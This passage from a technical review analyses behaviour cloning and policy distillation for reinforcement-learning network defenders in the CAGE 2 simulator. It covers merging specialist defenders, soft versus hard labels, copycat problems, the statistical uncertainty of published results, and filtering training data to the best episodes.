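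A larger loss may come from leaving out earlier evidence, because the copy's only input is the current 52 numbers. Suppose the current observation favours b_line by 4 to 1, but each of the ten before it favoured red_meander by 1.5 to 1. If these were independent evidence, the ten would together favour red_meander by about 58 to 1, and all eleven would favour it by about 14 to 1. A copy without memory would still act on the 4 to 1 for b_line. The real loss is smaller, since the 52 numbers preserve some traces of earlier exploits. Adding past observations or previous actions to the input would recover more of the earlier evidence.

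A defender that plans ahead can use both its memory and probing actions. The planner in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) tracks possible network states, as Le and Stadler's defender does, and simulates possible futures before each move. It could choose Analyse because the result would improve later decisions. When the two attackers were equally likely, its mean return was −14.43 over 100 steps, with 15 seconds of search per move. This is exactly the average of its returns against each attacker alone, −12.98 and −15.87, and the same pattern holds at every other search time, so Hammar and colleagues probably calculated the mixed figures from the fixed-attacker ones. If the planner knew the attacker's strategy in the fixed scenarios, the mixed figures do not show how well it copes with uncertainty about the attacker.

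### Fictitious self-play as a comparison

Merging specialists resembles an established method for games with hidden information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) trained poker-playing agents, each with two neural networks. One network uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response, the strategy that does best against the other players' past behaviour. The other learns the average of the agent's own recorded best responses through supervised classification, with the same loss as behaviour cloning. In Leduc poker, a small game, these average strategies approached a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

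Their formula for averaging two strategies has the same form as the one for merging specialists:

$$\sigma(s,a) \propto \lambda_1 x_1(s)\,\pi_1(s,a) + \lambda_2 x_2(s)\,\pi_2(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is everything the player knows at that point, $\lambda_k$ is the share of strategy $k$, and $x_k(s)$ is the probability that the player's own choices under that strategy lead to $s$. The opponents' choices cancel out because both strategies face the same opponents. The defender's specialists face different attackers, so the attackers' choices do not cancel out, and the defender's weights also include evidence about which attacker is present.

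Each policy's share of the data matters in the poker program too. Heinrich and Silver stored a random sample of all the best responses a player had used, so the average still included early ones. When they stored only the most recent ones, learning diverged.

The success of this method only weakly supports merging specialists. Each best response in the poker program trains against a mixture of the opponents' past strategies and has to do well without being told which one it faces, whereas a CAGE specialist trains against a single known opponent. The poker program also repeats the cycle, so the next round of best responses can exploit a weakness in an average strategy, and the averages adjust. Specialists are merged only once, with no further training to correct the merged policy.

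Heinrich and Silver assume that a player remembers all its earlier observations and actions. Playing the averaged policy is then equivalent to picking one strategy at the start of the game and keeping it to the end. A copy that sees only the current observation doesn't meet this assumption, so it can follow the b_line specialist at one step and the red_meander specialist at the next.

Foley and Highnam's random selector gives a rough idea of how much switching between specialists can lower returns. If it had picked one specialist for each whole episode, its mean return against b_line would have been about −25, halfway between the specialists' −10.80 and −38.52. Its actual mean return was −41.68, worse than using the wrong specialist throughout, probably because it picked again at every step, as the trained selector did, and neither specialist could complete a plan. A merged copy would lose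 less because it weights the specialists according to the evidence, and many observations will strongly favour one of them.

### Conflicting labels and the variational autoencoder

Farooq and Kunz (2025) worried about conflicting labels, where rows with the same or nearly the same observation have different actions. They also listed the reverse case, where different observations have the same action, but this is harmless, just as a spam filter can give many different messages the same label.

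Their answer was a new classifier, VAE-V, a variant of the variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. A variational one adds random noise to the compressed version, which pushes it to give similar inputs similar codes. VAE-V keeps the noisy compression but outputs an action instead of rebuilding the observation:

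1. Two layers of units process the 52 numbers and produce 18 means $\mu_j$ and 18 variances $\sigma_j^2$.
2. The program draws 18 random numbers, each from a normal distribution with the corresponding mean and variance.
3. Two more layers turn these numbers into probabilities for the 145 actions, and the defender takes the most probable one.

The loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty,

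$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{18}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

which is zero if every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. At that point the 18 numbers would be pure noise and contain no information about the observation. The network has to pay to keep any detail, so it tends to keep only what helps it to predict the action.

VAE-V cannot resolve a conflict between two identical observations. They produce the same means and variances, and therefore the same action probabilities, so the best it can do is still the weighted average in the mixture formula. Only extra information, such as the history of the episode, could separate them. If two observations differ only slightly, such as in whether an unimportant office machine shows a scan, the penalty encourages the network to treat them alike and pool their rows. This should help with rare observations, which have few examples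 among the 16,000 training rows.

The random draw in step 2 may also have helped VAE-V. Scikit-learn's network returns the most probable action, so it can keep repeating the same decoy. VAE-V's choices could vary if it still drew random numbers during the tests. Farooq and Kunz did not test VAE-V with the noise switched off or compare it with an ordinary network of the same size, so the cause of any improvement is unclear.

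### Results on the training network

Farooq and Kunz ran each defender for 100 episodes against each attacker. The table gives mean returns, with standard deviations across episodes in brackets. They published the separate results for VAE-V and the selectors only as charts. The last row is the sum of each specialist's mean return against its own attacker.

| Defender | b_line, 100 steps | red_meander, 100 steps | Sum, 100 steps | Sum, 50 steps |
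|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_line specialist | −53.68 (22.41) | −87.20 (21.10) | −140.88 | −57.40 |
| red_meander specialist | −64.30 (26.80) | −58.66 (17.00) | −122.96 | −58.83 |
| Copy: neural network | −55.20 (25.40) | −62.50 (18.00) | −117.70 | −52.39 |
| Copy: support vector machine | −56.20 (26.60) | −68.41 (24.17) | −124.61 | −52.92 |
| Copy: VAE-V | | | −110.90 | −50.40 |
| Selector, 5% errors | | | −117.60 | −50.40 |
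| Selector, 10% errors | | | −123.10 | −52.30 |
| Selector, 15% errors | | | −126.60 | −54.00 |
| Selector, 20% errors | | | −127.43 | −55.40 |
| Selector, no errors (calculated) | −53.68 | −58.66 | −112.34 | −48.97 |

The best evidence for merging comes from testing the neural network against each attacker separately. It scored 1.5 points below the b_line specialist against b_line and 3.8 below the red_meander specialist against red_meander, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Against red_meander it scored almost 25 points above the b_line specialist, far more than chance could explain. One small classifier had learned most of what both specialists could do, which retraining a specialist had not achieved.

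The support vector machine was less successful. Over 100 steps its summed return was 1.65 points below the red_meander specialist's, so merging did not beat the best specialist with every classifier. Over 50 steps all three copies beat both specialists. (Farooq and Kunz also tested the copies on altered networks, where the order of the classifiers changed.)

VAE-V had the highest sum over 100 steps, 6.7 points ahead of the selector with 5% errors. But the error rates are assumed, and nobody measured how often a real selector would be wrong with these specialists. Foley and Highnam's selector did about as well as a perfect one, so it seems reasonable to compare the copies with a selector that makes no errors. VAE-V leads that selector by only 1.4 points over 100 steps and trails it by 1.4 over 50, while the neural network trails it by 5.4 over 100. These results suggest that merging can give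 a single policy roughly the performance of a selector, but there is little sign that the policy is better than a good selector.

Whether the neural network outperforms the red_meander specialist also depends on the mixture of attackers. The network was 9.1 points better than the specialist against b_line and 3.8 points worse against red_meander, so its expected return is higher only if b_line makes up more than about 30% of attacks.

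### How certain the lead is

Over 100 steps the neural network's summed return was 5.26 points better than that of the best specialist. Returns vary widely between episodes, and the published standard deviations make it possible to estimate how much of this lead could be luck. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25.4^2 + 18^2 + 26.8^2 + 17^2}{100}} \approx 4.4$$

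The lead is about 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% interval is roughly −3.5 to 14. Two equally good defenders would produce a difference at least this large in about a quarter of such tests. About 560 episodes per attacker would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size, and running them in a simulator takes little compute. In the competition, Kiely and colleagues used 1,000 episodes for each setting.

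The evidence is better for short episodes. Over 50 steps, the network led the best specialist by 5.0 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so chance variation between episodes probably doesn't explain the lead. If VAE-V's returns varied about as much as the network's, its 12.1-point lead over 100 steps would also be unlikely to be luck, but its 6.8-point lead over the network would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Farooq and Kunz note that VAE-V's advantage over the b_line specialist against b_line is not statistically significant.

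These calculations account only for chance variation between test episodes. Training results also vary by chance, depending on the initial weights and the actions the specialists happen to try. Neither paper reports training the specialists or the copies with more than one seed, and running more test episodes on the same trained networks would not measure this variation. The 2025 paper does not replicate the 2024 results, because it repeats the 2024 returns for the specialists and the first two copies.

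Results from a later challenge, CAGE 4, suggest that the random seed used in training can greatly change a defender's score. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, retrained a published defender called KEEP with three seeds, after repairing faults in its training program. The mean returns ranged from −316.72 to −189.97, a spread of almost 127 points, while the 95% interval for the released version, based on four sets of random action choices, was about 23 points wide. Even without retraining, two runs of the same policy on the same 100 simulator seeds could differ by 14.9 points. CAGE 4 has a larger network, several defenders and 500-step episodes, so these numbers do not carry over to CAGE 2, but Wolk and colleagues also noticed high variance between seeds there.

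A better test would train perhaps ten pairs of specialists with different seeds, make a copy from each pair and compare every copy with its own teachers. A weak pair of specialists would lower its copy's score as well as its own, so differences in specialist quality would partly cancel. The remaining variation would show how reliably merging works.

The test would also need a defender trained against both attackers from the start, which neither paper includes. Such a defender earns rewards while it is uncertain about the attacker, so it can learn to probe or to choose a safe compromise. Wolk and colleagues trained a single PPO policy this way, picking one of the two attackers with equal probability for each episode. Over 100 steps, its mean returns were −17.04 against b_line and −22.82 against Meander. The sum, −39.86, is much better than VAE-V's −110.90, and even the organisers' untuned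 baseline reached −52.40. VAE-V probably scored lower mostly because Farooq and Kunz's specialists were weak. These results don't show that mixed training beats merging when both have the same resources, but they do show that a single policy can handle both attackers without merging.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025), in *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, used another simulator, YAWNING-TITAN, to compare specialists, each trained against one of two attackers, with defenders trained against both. One attacker tried to control 80% of the network, as ransomware might, and the other wanted the data on a single valuable machine. The defenders trained against both did better on average than either specialist, although they had met each attacker only about half as often. All the defenders performed poorly, however, with a best average win rate of 17.6% and a best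 win rate of 4.6% against the second attacker.

A fair comparison would be easy to run in Farooq and Kunz's setup. Their two specialists trained for 100,000 steps each, so a single PPO defender could train for 200,000 steps, with a randomly chosen attacker in each episode and the same tuning effort.

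## What a learner can recover from observation-action pairs

Behaviour cloning can recover the teacher's whole policy, including the probability of every action, if the classifier minimises log loss, the copy receives the teacher's full input, and at least one setting of the classifier's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that under these conditions the copy's behaviour converges to the teacher's as the number of recorded episodes grows, whether the teacher is deterministic or stochastic.

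*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives the guarantee in a compact form. If $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the classifier could represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{12 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's and the teacher's distributions over episodes. It is 0 if the two policies produce each episode with the same probability, and it is at most 1. The horizon does not appear in the bound, so a researcher who records longer episodes does not need to record more of them.

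The bound is very loose for a realistic classifier. The network that Farooq and Kunz fitted has about 2,100 weights. At 32 bits per weight, it can represent $2^{67{,}200}$ policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 46,600. The bound falls below 1 only after some 560,000 episodes, but their recordings probably contained about 200. Classifiers usually learn from far fewer examples than worst-case bounds require, so the theorem explains why cloning can work but is little help in deciding how much to record.

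Even a copy that meets all these conditions matches the teacher only in situations the teacher gets into. With less data or a smaller classifier, the copy will make mistakes, and the pairs contain no information about which mistakes matter.

### Equal losses with unequal consequences

The training loss can be the same for a harmless error and a harmful one. Suppose the attacker has taken the operational server and the teacher chooses Restore, but the copy gives Restore a probability of 0.01. In another observation-action pair, the teacher places one of two equally effective decoys, and the copy gives that decoy a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. Each pair adds 4.6 to the loss and counts as one classification error. Choosing the other decoy loses no points, but each step without the Restore can lose 11 points, 10 for the disruption and 1 for the attacker's control of the server.

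The copy may also keep missing the Restore. If it has no memory and always takes its most probable action, it will make the same mistake at every step while the observation stays the same. With 30 steps left, it could lose 330 points. A test on held-out pairs would still count only one error, because the teacher restored the server at once, so the emergency takes up a single row.

Saving the rewards would not fill this gap, because they show only what followed the teacher's own actions. If the teacher always restored the server promptly, no row shows what happens otherwise. For that, a researcher needs the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the teacher choose every later action. Subtracting $V(s)$, the expected return if the teacher chooses this action too, gives the advantage:

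$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The decoy swap has an advantage of 0. Delaying the Restore by one step has an advantage of about −11.

A standard identity, used by Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, connects advantages to the copy's return. For episodes with a fixed horizon it reads

$$J(\text{copy}) = J(\text{teacher}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{copy}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

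where $J$ is the expected return and the average runs over episodes in which the copy acts. The copy's return therefore depends on the advantages of its actions in the states it reaches. Log loss on the teacher's records includes neither.

Moving closer to a better teacher can even make a copy worse for a while. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) has an example with a single decision and three possible actions:

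| | Reward | Copy's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Middling action | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bad action | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 |

The teacher earns a higher average reward than the copy, but it also chooses the bad action more often. A small update towards the teacher takes probability from the middling action and gives most of it to the bad one, so the copy's average reward falls. The paper proves this for one training method, and an ordinary gradient step on the log loss over the three action scores has the same effect. The reward recovers to 0.325 if training continues until the copy matches the teacher, but it may not reach that level if training stops partway.

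Someone who still has the teacher and the simulator can estimate the missing values. The program restores a saved state, forces one action, lets the teacher finish the episode and averages the return over several runs. With 50 steps left, comparing the teacher's action with the copy's over 20 runs each takes 2,000 decisions. Wolk and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds per decision for one PPO network, so the comparison would take about half a second plus the simulator's own running time. This would be practical for every row on which the copy and the teacher disagree.

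### Observations the teacher never met

If an observation never occurs in the records, the copy's action for it does not affect the loss. The action then depends on the type of classifier. A decision tree applies its tests to the new observation and returns the most common action among the recorded rows that gave the same test results. A neural network extrapolates from its weights. Given the same unfamiliar attack, two copies with identical scores on the recorded data could choose different actions, one Restore and the other Sleep, and both could assign their choice a high probability.

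Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that a nearly deterministic teacher makes this problem worse. It visits a small fraction of the possible states, although it may have learned to deal with many others during training. Anything it learned about those other states remains in its network and is missing from the pairs.

Some of what the recorded pairs leave out can be recovered without running more episodes. According to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a teacher can supply training targets for any state, however the program reached it. On the CAGE network, each of the 13 machines has four alternative patterns, so changing one machine's pattern at a time would turn each recorded observation into 52 new ones, all of which the teacher could label. However, many of these observations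 could never occur in the simulator, and the teacher's response to those may be as arbitrary as the copy's.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is the single action the teacher took. A soft label is the teacher's full set of action probabilities, $\pi_T(a \mid o)$. With hard labels, the loss is the usual one for behaviour cloning, the average of $-\log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$ over all pairs. With soft labels, every action counts, weighted by the teacher's probability:

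$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a} \pi_T(a \mid o_i)\,\log \pi(a \mid o_i)$$

If the program drew the recorded actions at random from the teacher's probabilities, the two losses are equal on average, and with unlimited data they lead to the same copy. Soft labels remove the sampling noise, because each one records the teacher's exact probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives Remove a probability of 0.6 and Restore 0.4. After ten visits to the same observation, the share of Restores among the hard labels has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and it takes 96 visits to reduce this to 5. The difference between soft and hard labels is greatest for rare observations, which may appear only once.

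If the program always recorded the most probable action, the two losses produce different copies no matter how much data there is. Soft labels also rank the actions the teacher did not take, but *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) notes that they add hardly anything when the teacher gives one action nearly all the probability. Soft labels also cannot replace action values. A teacher may give one decoy a probability of 0.99 simply because training happened to settle on it, even though another would work just as well.

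The classic comparison comes from Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, which gave this kind of copying its name. Their teachers played Atari games using deep Q-networks, which estimate the value $q_a$ of each action and take the highest. To get soft labels, they converted the estimates into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in value affect the labels. Rusu and colleagues set it to 0.01, so two actions whose values differ by 0.01 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a difference of 0.1 gives the better action almost 100%. The labels therefore preserve near-ties but clearly favour the better action where the choice matters. They also tried hard labels and a copy that predicted the values directly. All the copies had the same architecture as the teacher, and the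 table gives their scores as percentages of the teacher's.

| Game | Predicting values | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

Soft labels did best in all four games, but only the gap in Breakout is large, and with one score per game the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Predicting the values did worst because the best action's value is often only slightly higher than the others, and a squared-error loss gives such small differences little weight.

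These results may overstate what soft labels would add for a network defender. Rusu and colleagues made their soft labels from value estimates, so the labels carried some information about the consequences of actions. A PPO teacher's action probabilities don't come from value estimates in this way, but they are easier to use. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) records them alongside the observations and trains on them directly, with no temperature to set. The radio-network controllers in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still needed a temperature because their teachers output action values.

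Czarnecki and colleagues show that swapping the two policies in the soft loss, so that the copy's probabilities weight the logarithm of the teacher's, produces a copy that puts all its probability on the teacher's most probable action.

The most recent comparison concerns language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) trained students on the single tokens in a teacher's answers, on the teacher's full probabilities at the same points in those answers, and on its full probabilities at points in the student's own answers. This separates what the labels contain from where the teacher provides them. The paper notes that if a student can represent any distribution, both of the soft losses it tested are minimised by matching the teacher. It attributes the differences in practice to the student's limited size, its training text and the optimisation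 procedure.

Farooq and Kunz used only hard labels, so their experiments cannot show whether soft labels would have improved the copied defenders. Trying soft labels would take little effort. Even a classifier that accepts only one action per row can use them if it supports row weights. The program writes the row once for each action and weights each copy by the teacher's probability for that action.

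### Copies too small to match the teacher

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that log-loss guarantees assume the classifier can represent the teacher, which a small copy may not be able to do. In Farooq and Kunz's ten-unit network, the scores of all 145 actions are weighted sums of the same ten numbers. A decision tree with seven tests has eight endpoints, or leaves, so it can choose at most eight different actions.

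A student may not need a network as large as its teacher's, however. Rusu and colleagues trained students of several sizes on ten Atari games. Students with a quarter as many weights as the teachers outscored them on average, those with 7% matched them, and those with 4% reached 84% of their scores. Reinforcement learning may need a large network to find a good policy that a much smaller one can represent.

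When a copy has to leave something out, ordinary cloning leaves out whatever is rare. Suppose 100 recorded observations end up in the same leaf of a tree. In 90 of them the network was quiet and the teacher placed a decoy, and in 10 the attacker held the operational server and the teacher used Restore. Cloning labels the leaf "decoy", which is right 90% of the time. But if each missed Restore loses 11 points and each needless one loses 1, "decoy" loses 110 points and "Restore" loses 90, so "Restore" is the better label even though it is wrong in 90 of the 100 rows. An extra test that separated the two groups would be better still, but a cloned tree may use its few tests for more common distinctions, such as which decoy goes on which machine.

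Li and colleagues build trees that take these consequences into account. Their method scores each possible test and label by the advantages of the resulting actions. A second version adds a penalty for every disagreement with the teacher. In CartPole, a simple task in which the program balances a pole on a cart, the teacher's return was 200, and the trees had these average returns over ten runs:

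| Maximum nodes | Ordinary cloning | Advantages only | Advantages and disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Using advantages alone worked badly for very small trees, because the method assumes that the copy will visit the same states as the teacher, and a tree that makes many errors soon reaches different ones. The penalty mostly fixes this, and the combined version was clearly better than cloning at 7 and 15 nodes. Across three simple tasks and six tree sizes, some version of the method had the best return in 15 of 18 cases. This comparison favours the method, because Li and colleagues tested four versions and chose the penalty's strength by the returns it produced.

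The method needs action values, which a PPO teacher does not provide. Li and colleagues derive them from the action probabilities by assuming that the teacher chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The advantage is then just the logarithm of the probability:

$$A(s,a) = \log \pi_T(a \mid s)$$

Under this assumption, saved soft labels would be enough to build such a tree. An action with a teacher probability of 0.001 has an advantage of −6.9, while two decoys at 0.45 each have the same advantage, −0.8. But a choice the teacher makes confidently out of habit would look like a high-stakes decision. Li and colleagues tried the approach with a PPO teacher in a driving simulator. The tree with the penalty had an average return of 16.05, compared with 15.42 for the tree from ordinary cloning and 16.57 for the teacher. Returns varied by about 7 points in either direction,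 so 100 test episodes are too few to distinguish the two trees.

### Previous actions as misleading inputs

A copy that receives only the current observation cannot use earlier evidence. Adding its previous action to the input gives it some history, but can make it perform much worse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with a driving example. A camera in the car records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well in the recordings, so a policy trained to copy the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. That policy will do well on held-out recordings but fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking.

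To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. Copies trained with this input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. In Pong, these copies predicted the teacher's held-out actions better but still scored lower. De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving experiment, in which a copy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not. On the road, the first copy travelled about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

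Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the teacher's successive actions are strongly correlated and the copy can easily work out the previous one. For example, a car waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light changes. A copy that repeats its last action is wrong only at the step when the light changes, but it never drives off. In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the copies' actions were easier to predict from the previous nine actions than the teachers' were. In the task with a running robot, some copies never started to move.

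Network defenders may well meet both conditions. Claypoole and colleagues observed that the two competition defenders they analysed usually defaulted to their most common type of action when they were not responding to an exploit. If a teacher repeats its previous action in 90 of 100 steps, a copy that always repeats the previous action is 90% accurate but misses every change, including the first response to an attack.

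Leaving out the previous action may not be enough if another input reveals it. The drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) relied on the last velocity command, and when that was removed from its input, it relied on the measured velocity instead. In the CAGE 2 observation, the "Remove applied" pattern reveals the previous action because it appears when the defender has just used Remove.

Some training methods discourage the shortcut. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system that hid the car's past movements in half the training examples, so the network had to use other cues. Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the copy's internal features, and penalise the copy when the predictions are good. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the copy can keep any information that the two actions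 share.

A different problem arises if the teacher acted on something the copy cannot observe. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a trader with private information who buys only when a price is about to rise. In the records, a profit follows every purchase. A model trained on these records can predict a price rise from its own decision to buy, although it has no private information. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and shows that they occur when a hidden factor affects both the recorded actions and the later observations.

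In the merged records of several specialists, the attacker's identity is a hidden factor of this kind. Suppose an observation fits both attackers equally well, and the b_line specialist places a certain decoy with a probability of 0.9 and the red_meander specialist with 0.1. In the records, 90% of the steps that follow this decoy come from the b_line specialist, so the previous action is good evidence about the attacker. In use, the copy places the decoy half the time whichever attacker is present. When it does, it gives the b_line specialist 90% of the weight at the next step, although its own random choice carried no information about the attacker. Relying on the previous action keeps the copy from switching between two plans at every step, but the copy picks its plan at random and needs later observations to correct it.

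In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, Farooq tested extra inputs of this kind by giving some copies the previous reward and others both the previous reward and the previous action. These copies had slightly better mean returns than copies without the extra inputs, but the differences were not statistically significant with either 50 or 100 steps per episode, so the copycat problem did no visible damage. However, each of these copies learned from one specialist and faced one attacker, so the attacker's identity was not a hidden factor. Farooq trained the merged copy without the extra inputs, so their effect when the attacker's identity is hidden, which is the riskier case, remains untested.

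A defender on a real network may never receive the previous reward, because the simulator calculates it from the true number of machines under the attacker's control, including those where the attacker got in undetected. An input of −1 could therefore reveal a compromised server that the 52 numbers miss, or show that the copy has just used Restore. Bates and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their measure of compromised machines, which they recommend for training and testing in a simulator but not as an input to a deployed defender.

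### Faults that the copy inherits

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim of imitation as replicating an expert, not in general outperforming one. A copy can still beat its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. If the teacher samples a bad action 2% of the time, a copy that always takes the most probable action will avoid it. This may partly explain why some of Rusu and colleagues' students outscored their teachers. The teacher's consistent mistakes look the same in the records as its good decisions.

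The two competition defenders had several habits that a copy would learn. About 56% of the winning entry's actions were Removes, but fewer than one in 200 of these could have removed an attacker. The rest were harmless in the simulator, which does not penalise Remove. In a training set, however, they would make up more than half the rows, and the classifier would use much of its capacity to predict which machine the teacher picked for a useless Remove.

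Claypoole and colleagues also found that 65–70% of both defenders' Restores were used on machines where Remove would have worked and avoided the penalty. This may be reasonable caution. Successful exploits gave user access only three or four times as often as privileged access, so Remove would fail in 20–25% of cases, and the observation does not show whether Remove worked. On an enterprise server, a failure that lasts more than about five steps loses more on average than the one-point penalty for Restore. The observation-action pairs alone don't show whether this habit is a fault or a sensible response to uncertainty.

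The defenders that Bates and colleagues trained with the standard penalties are a clearer case. They used Restore in about 86 of every 100 steps, 57 of them on enterprise machines. Defenders trained with the simpler reward used it in 66, only 3 of them on enterprise machines. Each Restore loses one point, so 86 of them lose far more than the leading competition entries lost in total. Better policies therefore exist under the standard penalties, but training apparently failed to find one. A copy could imitate this policy with high accuracy and would keep interrupting the servers. On a real network that could be worse than the penalty suggests because, as Claypoole and colleagues point out, the simulator gives the same penalty for a Restore however many people were using the machine.

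Some weaknesses don't appear in the records. Bates and colleagues show that an attacker can compromise a machine and lose it again within a single step, leaving the reward and the next observation the same as if nothing had happened. If a defender often lets this happen, a copy of it would too, and comparing their returns would not reveal the weakness.

Czarnecki and colleagues measured the effect of copying a faulty teacher in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, small mazes with rewards in some squares. They changed the teacher's preferred action in 25% of the states it visited. Students that fully imitated this teacher improved at first, then got worse as they learned its mistakes, and ended at 2 to 4 points. Adding the true rewards to their training raised their scores to about 6.5. The best method imitated the teacher only in states where the teacher's expected return was higher than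 the student's, and reached about 7, the teacher's full performance.

*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual actions in language models. Ordinary distillation with soft labels reinforces the actions to which the teacher gives high probability, whether or not they help the student complete the task. The paper's method instead gives positive weight to teacher actions that raise the student's expected reward and negative weight to those that lower it. Measuring that effect directly would require running the student separately from the point after each teacher action, so the method needs either many more runs or an estimate of their outcome.

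## Training only on the best episodes

Ordinary behaviour cloning gives a teacher's worst episodes the same weight as its best. If the recording program saved the rewards, a researcher can instead use filtered behaviour cloning, which ranks the episodes by return and trains the copy only on the best ones. The classifier and the loss stay the same, and the copy may perform better than its teacher.

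In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, Farooq trained policies on only the best episodes from the CAGE 2 network, and they outperformed the policies they imitated. The reason is harder to determine, because a high return can come from good decisions or from luck.

### Farooq's experiment

Farooq trained one PPO specialist against each attacker, collected 2,000 episodes of 100 steps from each specialist and kept the 5% with the highest returns. This left 100 episodes, or 10,000 pairs, per specialist, the same number Farooq and Kunz had used without filtering. Random forests gave the most consistent results of the classifiers Farooq tried.

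Each filtered copy of a single specialist had a significantly higher mean return than its teacher against the attacker the teacher had trained on, with a largest gain of 23%. Farooq then trained a general defender on the merged filtered records of both specialists and compared it with a copy trained on all the recorded episodes and with an error-free selector. The filtered copy did best in episodes of both 100 and 50 steps. Farooq puts the gain for general defenders at about 18% over reinforcement learning alone.

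All returns in this scenario are negative, so a 23% gain presumably means 23% fewer penalty points. The specialist that Farooq and Kunz trained against b_line had a mean return of −53.68, which a gain of that size would raise to about −41. The leading competition entry scored about −14, so filtering may improve considerably on a weak teacher and still produce a weak defender.

The lead over the error-free selector is the most surprising result, because merging alone should not produce it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model trained on several experts can outperform all of them. One way is "skill selection", where each expert supplies more of the data on the inputs it handles better, so the model learns which expert to follow. But an error-free selector already follows the right specialist, so to beat it, the copy probably has to choose better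 actions than the specialists themselves.

Farooq also writes that general defenders do worse than specialised ones, which seems to contradict the general defender's lead over the selector. Both statements can be true if the selector switched between the original PPO specialists, while the specialised defenders that did better were the filtered copies. In that case, a selector that switched between the two filtered copies would be stronger, and might well outperform the general defender.

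### During or after training

Farooq's description doesn't make clear whether the 2,000 episodes took place during training or after it. According to the method section, the pairs come from episodes in which the "RL-trained" defender faces its attacker, which implies that training was already over. According to the experiments section, each defender undergoes "rigorous training over 2000 episodes". The top 5% is mentioned right after that, which suggests that the pairs came from training itself.

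If the episodes came from training, filtering could easily improve the data. A PPO policy starts out choosing almost at random and improves, so most of the best episodes would come from its last and best versions. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses records collected throughout training and describes them as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour. A copy trained on all of them would imitate many half-trained defenders, and its poor result would show only that unfiltered training records are bad data to imitate. The natural alternative would be to record the finished teacher.

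If the episodes were collected after training, they all came from one fixed policy, so their returns would differ only because of randomness in the teacher's choice of actions and in the simulation.

The second reading is more likely. The same passage on the experiments describes "each trained defensive agent" as collecting the data, and Farooq and Kunz had copied finished specialists in their earlier work. Perhaps the 2,000 episodes were used for PPO training, and the number of recorded episodes is missing. The 2,000 episodes total 200,000 steps, a plausible length for PPO training given that the earlier specialists trained for 100,000 steps. The rest of this section assumes a finished teacher.

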